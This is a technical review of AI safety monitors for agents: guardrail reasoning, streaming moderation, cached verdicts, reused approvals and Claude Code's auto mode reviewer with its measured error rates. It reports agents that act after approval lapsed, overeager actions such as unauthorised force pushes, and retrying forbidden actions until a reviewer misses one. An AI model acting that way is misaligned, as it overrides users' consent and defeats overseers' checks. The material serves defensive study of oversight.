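On the standard tests, one sentence of reasoning worked as well as about 300 tokens. The small advantage over no reasoning may have come from training on explanations rather than from writing them during review. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model to work in both modes, it scored 0.847 without reasoning and 0.846 with it. An operator could therefore train a reviewer on explanations and then skip them in use.

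Longer reasoning helped with custom policies, which the reviewer reads for the first time when it judges the item. Such a policy may contradict the reviewer's training, for example by allowing slurs in a game. Judging by a custom policy is closer to the work of a coding agent's reviewer, which applies one user's instructions to one command. The times in the table are averages for eight processors handling many items together, so a single item would probably take longer.

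In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) ran a stricter comparison by training the same one-billion-parameter model on the same 127,465 examples, once with reasoning before each verdict and once with the verdicts alone. F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. For a smaller model of a different design, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97.

Na argues that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na had the model write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. That alone is weak evidence, because a model that reasoned well would also keep reaching the same verdict. A probe of the model's activations gives more direct support. The probe's average confidence that an item was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and just before the verdict. Na limits the conclusion to models trained to reason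 this way on short moderation tasks, and expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a steady benefit from more computation in a reviewer that reasons through repeated internal steps without writing any words. Going from zero steps to six raised F1 from 80.92 to 83.78 and latency from 236 to 342 milliseconds. A reviewer that wrote out its reasoning took 4,408 milliseconds. However, the model had trained with six steps, and the experiment cut them short. A model trained to use two steps might lose less F1.

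The speed advantage of hidden reasoning also depends heavily on how busy the hardware is. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a hidden-reasoning reviewer was 133 times faster than its written-reasoning counterpart when judging one item at a time, but 23 times faster when judging 50 at once. Reconstructing the written explanation afterwards reduced the advantage to between 3.5 and 4.6 times.

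Operators can't enforce a time limit just by asking a model to be brief. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model solving mathematics problems used 433 tokens of reasoning when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, and its accuracy hardly changed. A reviewer with a firm latency budget needs either training on short reasoning or a hard cut-off with a rule for items whose reasoning it interrupts.

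### Reasoning when false positives must be rare

F1 at a model's usual cut-off can hide how poorly the model performs when deployment allows few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but at the usual cut-off their fine-tuned safety reviewer also blocked 15.3% of harmless items. When they tightened the cut-off to block only 1% of harmless items, the reviewer caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

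The cause was overconfidence, as a model became more certain of a wrong verdict while reasoning towards it. In one example, the estimated chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. If even a few per cent of harmless items score near 100%, the operator has to set the cut-off above them to avoid flagging them, and most of the harmful items then fall below it. Without reasoning, the wrong verdicts had more moderate scores, so a stricter cut-off removed them while missing fewer harmful items.

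Na found a similar gap. At a 1% false-positive rate, a small classifier that gave only a verdict caught 44.8% of harmful items, and a larger reasoning model caught 10.1%. The models differ in design as well as in reasoning, so Chegini and colleagues' comparison is the better evidence.

The gap narrowed when Chegini and colleagues allowed false-positive rates of 3% or 5%. This suggests that a reasoning reviewer is better suited to being the second stage of a cascade, after the first stage has cleared most harmless items, than to judging all traffic alone. However, none of these studies tested that arrangement, and the items a first stage escalates are harder than average.

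Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. When they told one model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall on a set of chatbot conversations rose from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same 1% false-positive rate. Across their tests, this narrowed but didn't close the gap. Averaging the scores from both modes worked better, but they tested it on a different task, detecting answers that source documents don't support. Averaging also requires running the slow mode every time, so it doesn't save any time.

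Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly. At a 1% false-positive rate, this method caught no harmful items on several datasets, probably because the scores were too coarse to offer many cut-offs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes the same difficulty with language models that give whole-number scores.

### Stopping harmful output partway

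Classifiers trained on complete replies judge unfinished ones poorly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the false-positive rate on unfinished replies was 37%. Their other results suggest that a larger model doesn't help. Between whole and partial replies, F1 fell by 7 points for a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters, 10 points for one with 1.5 billion, and 14 points for one with 7 billion. When trained on partial text, their detector stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first tenth of their length.

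Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check replies sentence by sentence because they think single tokens carry too little meaning to judge. Their system holds each sentence in a buffer and releases it to the user once the reviewer has cleared everything written so far. Across five test sets, it flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless replies at some point, with rates ranging from under 5% on some sets to 15% on another.

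Much of this performance came from training on unfinished replies. On one test set, it raised the share of harmful replies caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. Three widely used reviewers without such training wrongly flagged far more harmless replies, 45% to 59% of them on Yu and colleagues' own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. That set resembles SentGuard's training data, so it favours SentGuard.

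The buffer also hides most of the delay. Yu and colleagues calculated the added delay for an average reply of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses for every check, the checks add 576 milliseconds. If it writes the next piece during the check, only the last check adds delay, as long as writing a piece takes longer than checking one. At 320 tokens a second, writing is slightly faster than checking, and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

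These figures cover the time to finish a reply. The user also waits longer for the first words, because the system can't show a sentence until it is complete. At 20 tokens a second, a ten-token sentence takes half a second to write. The calculation assumes every check takes the same time, so it leaves out queues that form when many users share a reviewer.

Checking every token gives an earlier warning, but running a separate reviewer that often can take a lot of computation. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, compared three designs guarding the same small model on a single user's machine: a probe, a separate reviewer as large as the guarded model, and their own design. Theirs shares most of the guarded model's weights and stored computations, and adds a small set of trained adjustments to its upper layers. They set each reviewer's cut-off to flag at most 5%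 or 1% of harmless replies.

| Reviewer | Harmful replies caught, 5% limit | Harmful replies caught, 1% limit | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 1.6% |
| Shared model | 83.6% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Separate model | 84.7% | 61.0% | 85.9% |

The shared reviewer caught nearly as much as the separate one at close to the probe's speed. It is fast because generating text for one user leaves much of the processor idle while the model's weights are fetched from memory, and the shared reviewer uses that idle capacity to run on weights that are already loaded. A server that handles many users at once has less idle capacity, so the extra delay there could be larger. The separate reviewer also looks unusually slow because it is as large as the model it checks. The same reviewer would add a much smaller percentage to the response time of a model 50 times its size.

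*ADTGuard* (2026) reports that checking every token from a larger guarded model, with eight billion parameters, added 2.33 milliseconds per token. This lengthened a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds.

Some of the computation a separate reviewer does is avoidable. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a reviewer that reads each new token once with one that rereads the whole reply after every 32 tokens. For a reply of 1,024 tokens, rereading means processing about 16,900 tokens, more than 16 times as many, unless the reviewer stores its earlier computations. In about 86% of cases, the first token flagged by the token-by-token reviewer was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe. On harder examples that included the model's reasoning, it caught about two thirds within the first 128 tokens. A user who sees the text immediately could read dozens of harmful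 words before the reviewer stops such a reply.

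## Experiments on cached verdicts and reused approvals

An operator who can't make each review fast enough can skip some reviews by reusing earlier verdicts. Most measurements of how safely this works come from *semantic caches*, which use similarity keys to reuse a chatbot's earlier answers for similar questions.

### How vCache limits wrong reuse

The simplest semantic caches reuse an answer whenever a new query's similarity to a cached one exceeds a fixed threshold. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested such a cache on 150,000 search queries. With a threshold of 0.80, the *hit rate*, the share of queries answered from the cache without calling the model, was 86%, but 34% of all queries got a wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the errors to 1.4% and the hit rate to 11%.

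No single threshold suits every entry, because some questions have many close neighbours that need different answers. *vCache* (2025) therefore describes a cache that learns a separate rule for each stored entry and keeps within an error rate δ that the operator chooses. When a new question's closest match is a particular entry, the cache sometimes calls the model anyway and records whether the fresh answer agrees with the stored one. It then fits a curve to these records, which estimates the chance that reuse is correct at similarity *s*:

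P(correct | *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*s* − *t*))).

Here *t* is the similarity at which reuse has a 50% chance of being right, and γ sets how steeply that chance rises with similarity around *t*.

A curve based on a handful of records may be too optimistic, so vCache uses a lower estimate, α, from less favourable curves that also fit the records. It reuses the answer with probability δ/(1 − α), capped at 1. If δ is 1% and α is 95%, the cache reuses the answer a fifth of the time, which reduces a 5% risk of error to 1%. Once α reaches 99%, it reuses the answer every time. The guarantee holds if the curve has the right shape and the questions are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover an adversary who picks questions to exploit a particular entry.

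### Few hits and an unspent budget

Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *vCache*, report up to 12.5 times as many hits as caches with fixed thresholds or specially trained embeddings, and error rates up to 26 times lower. Later tests found much smaller savings. Xin and Abouelseoud copied vCache's decision rule line by line from its published code and ran it on three test sets. With an error target of 1%, they got these results (the last column is the ratio of the two before it):

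| Test set | Hit rate | Wrong reuses, share of all requests | Wrong reuses, share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 1.21% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Search queries | 0.80% | 0.12% | 15% |
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.12% | 0.09% | 75% |

Even with a target of 7%, the highest hit rate was 3.57%. The cache reuses an entry only after four comparisons with fresh answers, and most entries never get that many. When a question arrives in many wordings, the cache may store several of them as separate entries, and a comparison with one doesn't count toward the others.

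The last column shows a weakness in the target, which counts wrong answers as a share of all requests. A cache with few hits can therefore meet the target even if most of the answers it reuses are wrong. The exact shares are uncertain because the test labels are noisy. Xin and Abouelseoud had people check a sample and concluded that the labels overstate the errors. However, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that human reviewers were stricter than the labels on search queries.

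Cui and colleagues' version of vCache had hit rates of 16% on chatbot prompts and 3.5% on search queries at the same 1% target, so the savings depend heavily on the implementation and the order of the traffic. One possible reason is that Xin and Abouelseoud stored every request as a new entry, and evidence about each entry accumulates faster when a cache stores fewer of them.

vCache was more cautious than necessary in both tests. In Cui and colleagues' tests on three randomly ordered streams of requests, it made only 12% to 55% of the errors the operator had permitted. Between 33% and 64% of its decisions concerned entries with fewer than four comparisons. It also applies the limit to each request separately, so a very safe reuse can't make up for a riskier one. Suppose nine requests each carry a 0.1% risk and the tenth carries a 5% risk. Reusing all ten answers gives an average risk of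 0.59%, which is within a 1% target, but vCache would reuse the tenth answer only 20% of the time.

Cui and colleagues' alternative, Surplus, pools evidence across paraphrases and applies the error limit to the stream as a whole. It calls the model on a random share of the requests it would otherwise answer from the cache, and tightens its rule when these checks find too many errors. At the 1% target, it raised the hit rate to 26% on chatbot prompts and 6.9% on search queries. It stayed within the target in all 15 combinations of stream and target, while vCache exceeded the target by 43% in one combination, on a stream sorted by topic. A fixed threshold chosen from the first tenth of that stream produced more than 11 times the permitted errors at the 1% target.

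Another way to raise the hit rate is to have a second model check doubtful matches. Xin and Abouelseoud calculated that a perfect checker would add up to 21 percentage points on chatbot prompts and 28 on search queries, with no more errors than a fixed threshold. A small off-the-shelf model added only 1 to 3 points on chatbot prompts and made results worse on search queries. After training on examples from each test set, it added up to 6.9 points on chatbot prompts and 2.3 on search queries. Each check took about 33 milliseconds. Between 27% and 58% of requests needed one, depending on the test set, so checking added an average of 9 to 19 milliseconds per request.

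The check doesn't have to delay the user. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apple design that handles a doubtful request normally, then asks a judge whether a stored answer would have served. If the judge approves, later repeats can use that answer. In simulation, this produced up to 3.9 times as many replies from a store of vetted answers, though the simulated judge never made a mistake. A real judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also tested and agreed with people on 99 of 100 doubtful pairs.

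### What carries over to verdicts

All these tests cached answers to questions rather than safety verdicts. The shortage of evidence probably applies to verdicts too, because an agent's commands vary at least as much as search queries do. Verdicts are easier to compare than answers, since two verdicts either match or they don't.

That simplicity creates a problem when harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 close matches to an approved command needs a block, four comparisons will all agree with the stored approval 99.6% of the time, but they provide almost no evidence about the dangerous case. The error target has the same weakness. If 1 in 1,000 commands is harmful, a cache that approved every command would be wrong on 0.1% of requests, a tenth of what a 1% target permits. An operator would need a separate limit on wrong approvals as a share of harmful commands, and many known harmful commands to test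 it. Pooling risk across requests, as Surplus does, suits trivia questions better than irreversible deletions, because many safe approvals don't compensate for a lost branch.

vCache's guarantee also limits disagreement with the model, which may itself be wrong. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, built their own version of vCache and tested it on hard questions that require several facts. The five models behind it answered only 8% to 38% of the questions correctly. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's hits were wrong when Zhou and colleagues compared them with the correct answers, because the cache faithfully repeated the models' mistakes. The benchmark was unusually hard for these models, so other caches should do better, but a verdict cache would repeat its reviewer's mistakes in the same way.

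Zhou and colleagues also studied how a system can detect that a stored answer has gone stale when nobody announces the change. Many AI systems keep a tally for each stored item, adding a point for a success and subtracting one for a failure. If a change raises an item's failure rate from 5% to 25%, the item still succeeds three times as often as it fails, so its score keeps rising. A statistically efficient test compares how likely each outcome is before and after such a change. A failure is five times as likely after the change, while a success is only about a fifth less likely, so a failure should count about seven times as much as a success.

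Zhou and colleagues' method tests each item before trusting it and weighs later failures. On questions whose facts had changed, tallies let through 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as this method did. For safety verdicts, the method would need regular evidence of whether reused approvals were correct. Random repeat reviews could provide some of that evidence, but it would be only as reliable as the reviewer.

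### Reusing a person's approval

Reusing a person's approval calls for a stricter test than similarity. *Guarded Commits* proposes a system for irreversible actions, such as merging code into the main version of a project. It reuses an earlier human decision only if three conditions hold:

- the policy is the same version as before
- the new case matches the old one exactly, after the system has removed differences that don't matter, such as the style of line endings
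- the earlier reviewer's credentials are still valid and sufficient for the new decision.

If any condition fails, a person reviews the case. Each reuse creates a new record that points back to the original decision, and a reused decision can't serve as the basis for another reuse. An agent can't skip the check, because a separate program holds the password needed to carry out the action.

The paper replays, in order, 271,035 recorded decisions from three kinds of work, reusing only earlier decisions, and compares each reused decision with the person's actual decision. The last column is again a ratio of the columns before it.

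| Decision | Records | Reviews avoided | Disagreement, share of all cases | Disagreement, share of reused decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code written by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | about 4% |
| Publishing machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 32% |
| Accepting a writing suggestion | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 38% |

Exact matching did not prevent disagreement, because some keys left out facts that the verdict depends on. The key for writing suggestions contains the preceding text, the prompt template and the policy version, but not the suggestion itself. The translation key contains the original text but not the draft translation. The key for code contains the proposed change and the results of automatic tests. It produced far less disagreement, but it was so detailed that it hardly ever matched. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary differences of taste,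 since two writers can judge the same suggestion differently.

The replay also tested fixed rules that approve whole classes of cases. A rule for changes that affect only documentation raised the share of code reviews avoided from 0.9% to 8.5%, while overall disagreement rose only to about 0.1%. A rule for short, low-risk translations avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but about 63% of the decisions it added differed from the human decision. The records made it easy to trace these disagreements to the rule, so an operator who kept similar records could find and withdraw a bad rule quickly.

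The recorded decisions include no information about reviewers' credentials, so the replay couldn't test the third condition on real data. The replay shows that the system can work with real records and how often the cases in them repeat. It couldn't measure how many harmful actions the system would prevent, because the records don't mark which decisions were mistakes.

### Rechecking only the facts that matter

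A cache with exact keys can't reuse an approval if anything in the key changes, even something irrelevant. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) proposes reusing only part of the review. The system stores an analysis of what an action would do and the facts the analysis used. It reuses the analysis while those facts stay the same, but checks each time whether the action is currently permitted.

Wang's example is an agent that refunds a customer $73 and notifies an internal help desk. If someone changes the colour theme of the company's dashboard, the analysis still holds, because it didn't depend on the theme. If the refund becomes $50, the system must analyse the action again. If the company lowers its refund limit from $80 to $40, the analysis is still correct, since the action would pay out $73, but the system must now refuse the action. A cache that stored the final verdict would have to include the limit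 in its key, or the system could reuse the old approval and pay the refund.

Reuse saved little in Wang's experiments. Compared with a full recheck of the same inputs, it reduced total computation by 3.49% in a JavaScript version and 1.79% in a Python version. In each language, the results for five of the twelve groups of test cases were compatible with no saving. The analyses were quick programs run on hand-written cases. Reuse might save much more where the analysis needs a slow language model, provided the system can list the facts the model relied on. Coverage was also limited, as Wang's system could represent only 5 of 16 ordinary tasks in a simulated bank.

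Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, apply the same idea to approvals that may wait hours or days before anyone acts on them. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one for $4,800, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their system records every fact and rule that the approval depended on. When one changes, it cancels the permission to pay and decides again. Changing the estimate back to $4,800 would not restore the old approval. The system also checks just before payment that the permission is still current.

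The alternative is to fingerprint the whole case file and cancel the approval whenever any part changes. Suppose a file has 200 facts that each change about once every 1,000 hours, and the approval depends on ten of them. After a day, a fingerprint of the whole file would match less than 1% of the time, while a fingerprint of the ten relevant facts would match 79% of the time. The whole-file method causes many needless reviews, but it detects every change to a relevant fact in the file. The selective method can miss a relevant change without warning if its list of relevant facts is incomplete.

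Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, a later change invalidated an approval. Their system identified all 15, stopped 14 of the actions in time, and arranged compensation for the one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never reconsidered an approval, so it could not catch any of the 15. The researchers acknowledge that a simple check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the larger claim. Because they wrote the cases themselves, the rate of 15 in 42 does not measure how often approvals become invalid in a real insurance office.

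### When the action no longer matches the approval

Published security flaws are better evidence that these failures happen in products people use. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories about flaws in three AI agents (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code) that their makers have since fixed. In each, the agent did something that the user's or operator's approval didn't cover.

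In five of the 17 cases, the approval still applied after something had changed. For example, a script's contents changed after someone approved it, or the operator tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never matched the action. Some products displayed one command and ran another, or applied an approval for one folder or machine to a different one. Expiring approvals sooner would limit the damage in the first five cases but do little for the other 12, which need a more complete key.

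Santos-Grueiro fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories and left out four doubtful cases, which makes the split between five and 12 more trustworthy. However, 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw. Advisories also cover only reported flaws, so they can't show how often an approval fails in everyday use or which product is safest.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that retained approvals raised the success rate of attacks on AI agents by up to 35.1 percentage points.

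To test whether agents notice for themselves that an approval has lapsed, Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while five models were working on a task. The instructions told each model to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. When nobody told them about the change, the four models that completed all 36 runs each went ahead without valid approval in 25 to 34 of them. In some of those runs, rereading the facts would have revealed the change.

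Telling the models about the change worked much better. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in one of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, although two smaller models went ahead in 10 and 15. Giving the models a tool to look up the approval's status helped only if they used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and went ahead in two, while Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 and went ahead in 22.

Earlier attempts to make agents plan around such changes had little success. TOCTOU-Bench, the benchmark that Lilienthal and Hong built in 2025, contains 66 office, banking and travel tasks. They judged that 56 of these tasks had a possible check-to-use gap. Using GPT-4o, a model far weaker than today's, they tried three defences:

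- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor detected 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Combining the check and the action into a single tool shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the defences reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is about three runs, which could easily be chance. Shortening the gap was the most effective defence, though mainly against accidental changes. The benchmark deliberately left out single-step tasks, and it counted gaps in which a change could matter, whether or not one occurred. Its percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents come to harm this way.

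Santos-Grueiro's solution leaves the final check to the service that carries out the action. The service verifies the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can change between the two. All the facts it checks must belong to the same approval. Suppose one approval covers version 7 of a file and is still in force, while another covers version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. If the service checks separately that some approval is in force and that some approval covers the current version, it will let the agent change version 8 even though no valid approval covers it.

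The proposed check prevented every unauthorised change in the tests, but this was guaranteed because the service and the test applied the same rule. Its speed is the more useful finding. On a request that took about 50 milliseconds, it added less than 1 millisecond on average compared with a simpler direct check. That is fast enough to run on every reused approval, but the check covers only the facts that the operator has configured the service to check.

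## Deployed reviewers of coding agents

Claude Code, one of the three products whose flaws Santos-Grueiro collected, now uses an automated reviewer by default. The feature, auto mode, began as a preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Few deployed reviewers are as well documented, because Anthropic has published error rates for each stage and a direct comparison with human approval.

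### The three tiers of auto mode

Most of the agent's actions never reach the reviewer. The first tier allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and any actions permitted by the user's own allow rules. The second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic leaves these edits to be reviewed afterward, since they can be undone using the project's version history. All other actions, including shell commands, requests to websites and edits outside the project, go to the third tier, where a model reviews them before they run.

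In the version tested in March, the reviewer received only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removed the agent's explanations, which might have led the reviewer to a wrong verdict, and the results of earlier actions, which might have contained hostile instructions from a web page. Anthropic also tested a reviewer that received everything, and it did worse on a set of harmful actions. A reviewer that received only the proposed actions missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

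If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it, because it can't see the results. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and passes the result to the reviewer, as Anthropic explained in August.

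### What the second stage removes

The first stage of the reviewer outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same material and reasons before deciding. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so prompt caching lets the second stage reuse nearly all of the first stage's input processing.

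Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to do the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
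| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives, but it also let through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The first stage flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions and the whole system blocked 83%, so the second stage let through (93.4 − 83) / 93.4, or about 11%, of the actions the first stage had flagged. For the data leaks, the same calculation gives (98.2 − 94.3) / 98.2, or about 4%. Anthropic measured the two stages together, so these figures already include any tendency of the stages to make the same mistakes.

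Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous commands are. If 1 in 1,000 reviewed commands is dangerous and the rates for overeager actions apply, then for every million commands reviewed, the second stage releases about 104 dangerous ones and 80,900 harmless ones that the first stage had flagged. That is roughly 780 harmless commands for each dangerous one. If a wrongful block delays the agent by one half-minute retry, the second stage saves about six and a half hours of the agent's time for each extra dangerous command it lets through. That saving is worthwhile if the damage would take an hour to clean up, but far from worthwhile if the command would erase a production database.

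### How far to trust the error rates

The 17% miss rate represents nine of only 52 overeager actions, and its 95% interval is about 8% to 30%. The first-stage rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. The estimate that the second stage released 11% of the overeager actions caught by the first is based on only five or six actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%. The leak figures are more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7% for the full system.

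The results on the overeager set probably look better than they should, because Anthropic adjusted the first stage using that set and because it leaves out any action subtle enough to fool both the employee and the later checks.

The false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from a larger sample, about 40 blocks in 10,000 actions. At that rate, a session with 100 reviewed commands has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". It may be, but wrongful blocks alone would produce the same 10% if a typical session had 26 reviewed commands.

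After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user to decide. The limit is meant to keep an agent from trying variations on a forbidden action until one passes. The protection is partial. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because attempts at the same goal resemble one another.

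### Mistaking earlier consent for present consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer would treat this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Sometimes the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

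A verdict cache with an incomplete key makes the same mistake. Misread consent may also be why the second stage let through a larger share of overeager actions than of data leaks. A reviewer that reasons at length has more chances to find something that looks like consent, and there is more of it to find when a user wants a branch tidied up than when the user's passwords are about to be sent to a stranger.

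Under the stricter current rules described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch of a force push. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. If a user prohibits an action, for example by saying "don't push", the reviewer blocks it until the user withdraws the instruction, even if the agent believes the reason for it has passed.

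Refusals therefore apply more broadly than approvals, but they don't always last. The reviewer finds a prohibition by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. If the condensed version omits the sentence "don't push", the prohibition is lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule in their settings instead.

### A comparison with human approval

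A false-negative rate of 17% looks less bad when compared with what people catch. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. It had hired them through a research vendor, and they believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

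The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also counted 800 commands that auto mode alone blocked and six that only the tester blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring a tester's approval on top of auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers were inattentive and most of the commands they did catch were ones auto mode would have blocked anyway.

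The testers also performed worse as the session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, because those who click quickly get there sooner. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

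A better reason for caution is that Anthropic makes the product, paid for the study and used the result to justify changing the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than developers are at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were also meant to be obvious, and auto mode did somewhat worse on the real overeager actions. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error.

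These limits are unlikely to explain the gap, because developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match auto mode on these commands. The experiment is good evidence that people who approve requests all day miss obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who sees one request a week and knows that it concerns a production database. The same users who refuse only 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do refuse more often when the question is rarer and more substantial. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

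Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Some of Vorwerck's interviewees leave auto mode for their riskiest work, such as changes to live infrastructure, and that alone would make the manual sessions look worse.

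### Standing approvals that cover everything

Many users had already written rules to avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It gives figures of 5% for users who allowed every shell command and another 43% for those who allowed any command that begins with the name of an interpreter, such as Python. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are shares of the rule-writers, about half did.

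A rule that allows all commands starting with "python" allows almost everything, because the interpreter runs whatever program it is given, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. The rule is like a cached verdict whose key includes the tool's name but not what the tool is about to do.

Claude Code suspends these broad rules while a session is in auto mode. Otherwise, the commands most capable of doing damage would skip the reviewer, and users with the broadest rules would get the least protection. Anthropic calls its list of suspended rules a best effort and accepts that it will always be incomplete.

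Narrow rules, such as one that allows the project's test command, stay in force. They are safer than broad rules, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a narrow rule can still admit a destructive argument that its author didn't foresee. A rule that allows the test command also doesn't restrict the contents of the tests, which the agent may have edited since the user wrote the rule. An optional setting suspends every shell rule and sends each command to the reviewer, so commands that used to run immediately have to wait for a verdict.

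### Delay, missing verdicts and later changes

At launch, Anthropic said only that auto mode might have a "small impact" on latency. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the delay in seconds. The escalation rate allows a rough guess. If auto mode's two stages took as long as the one-word and reasoned verdicts in *SAFETY SENTRY*, and the first stage escalated 8.5% of commands, the average reviewed command would wait 0.28 seconds and escalated commands would wait about 1.7 seconds.

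Automated review adds latency, but it also saves time otherwise spent waiting for a person. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A user at lunch can easily delay an agent by an hour, so a review of a second or two hardly matters for unattended work.

In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the agent's own model requests, which removes the separate call to the reviewer. On a direct connection, this check fails closed. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, Claude Code denies the action if the check times out and usually lets the agent try again, but it stops the agent after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

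Claude Code has a different rule for conversations too long for its own reviewer to read. If it can't shorten the conversation by itself and a user is present, it asks the user to decide. Claude Code can also deny a command that an add-on has altered since the server reviewed it, which closes one form of the check-to-use gap.

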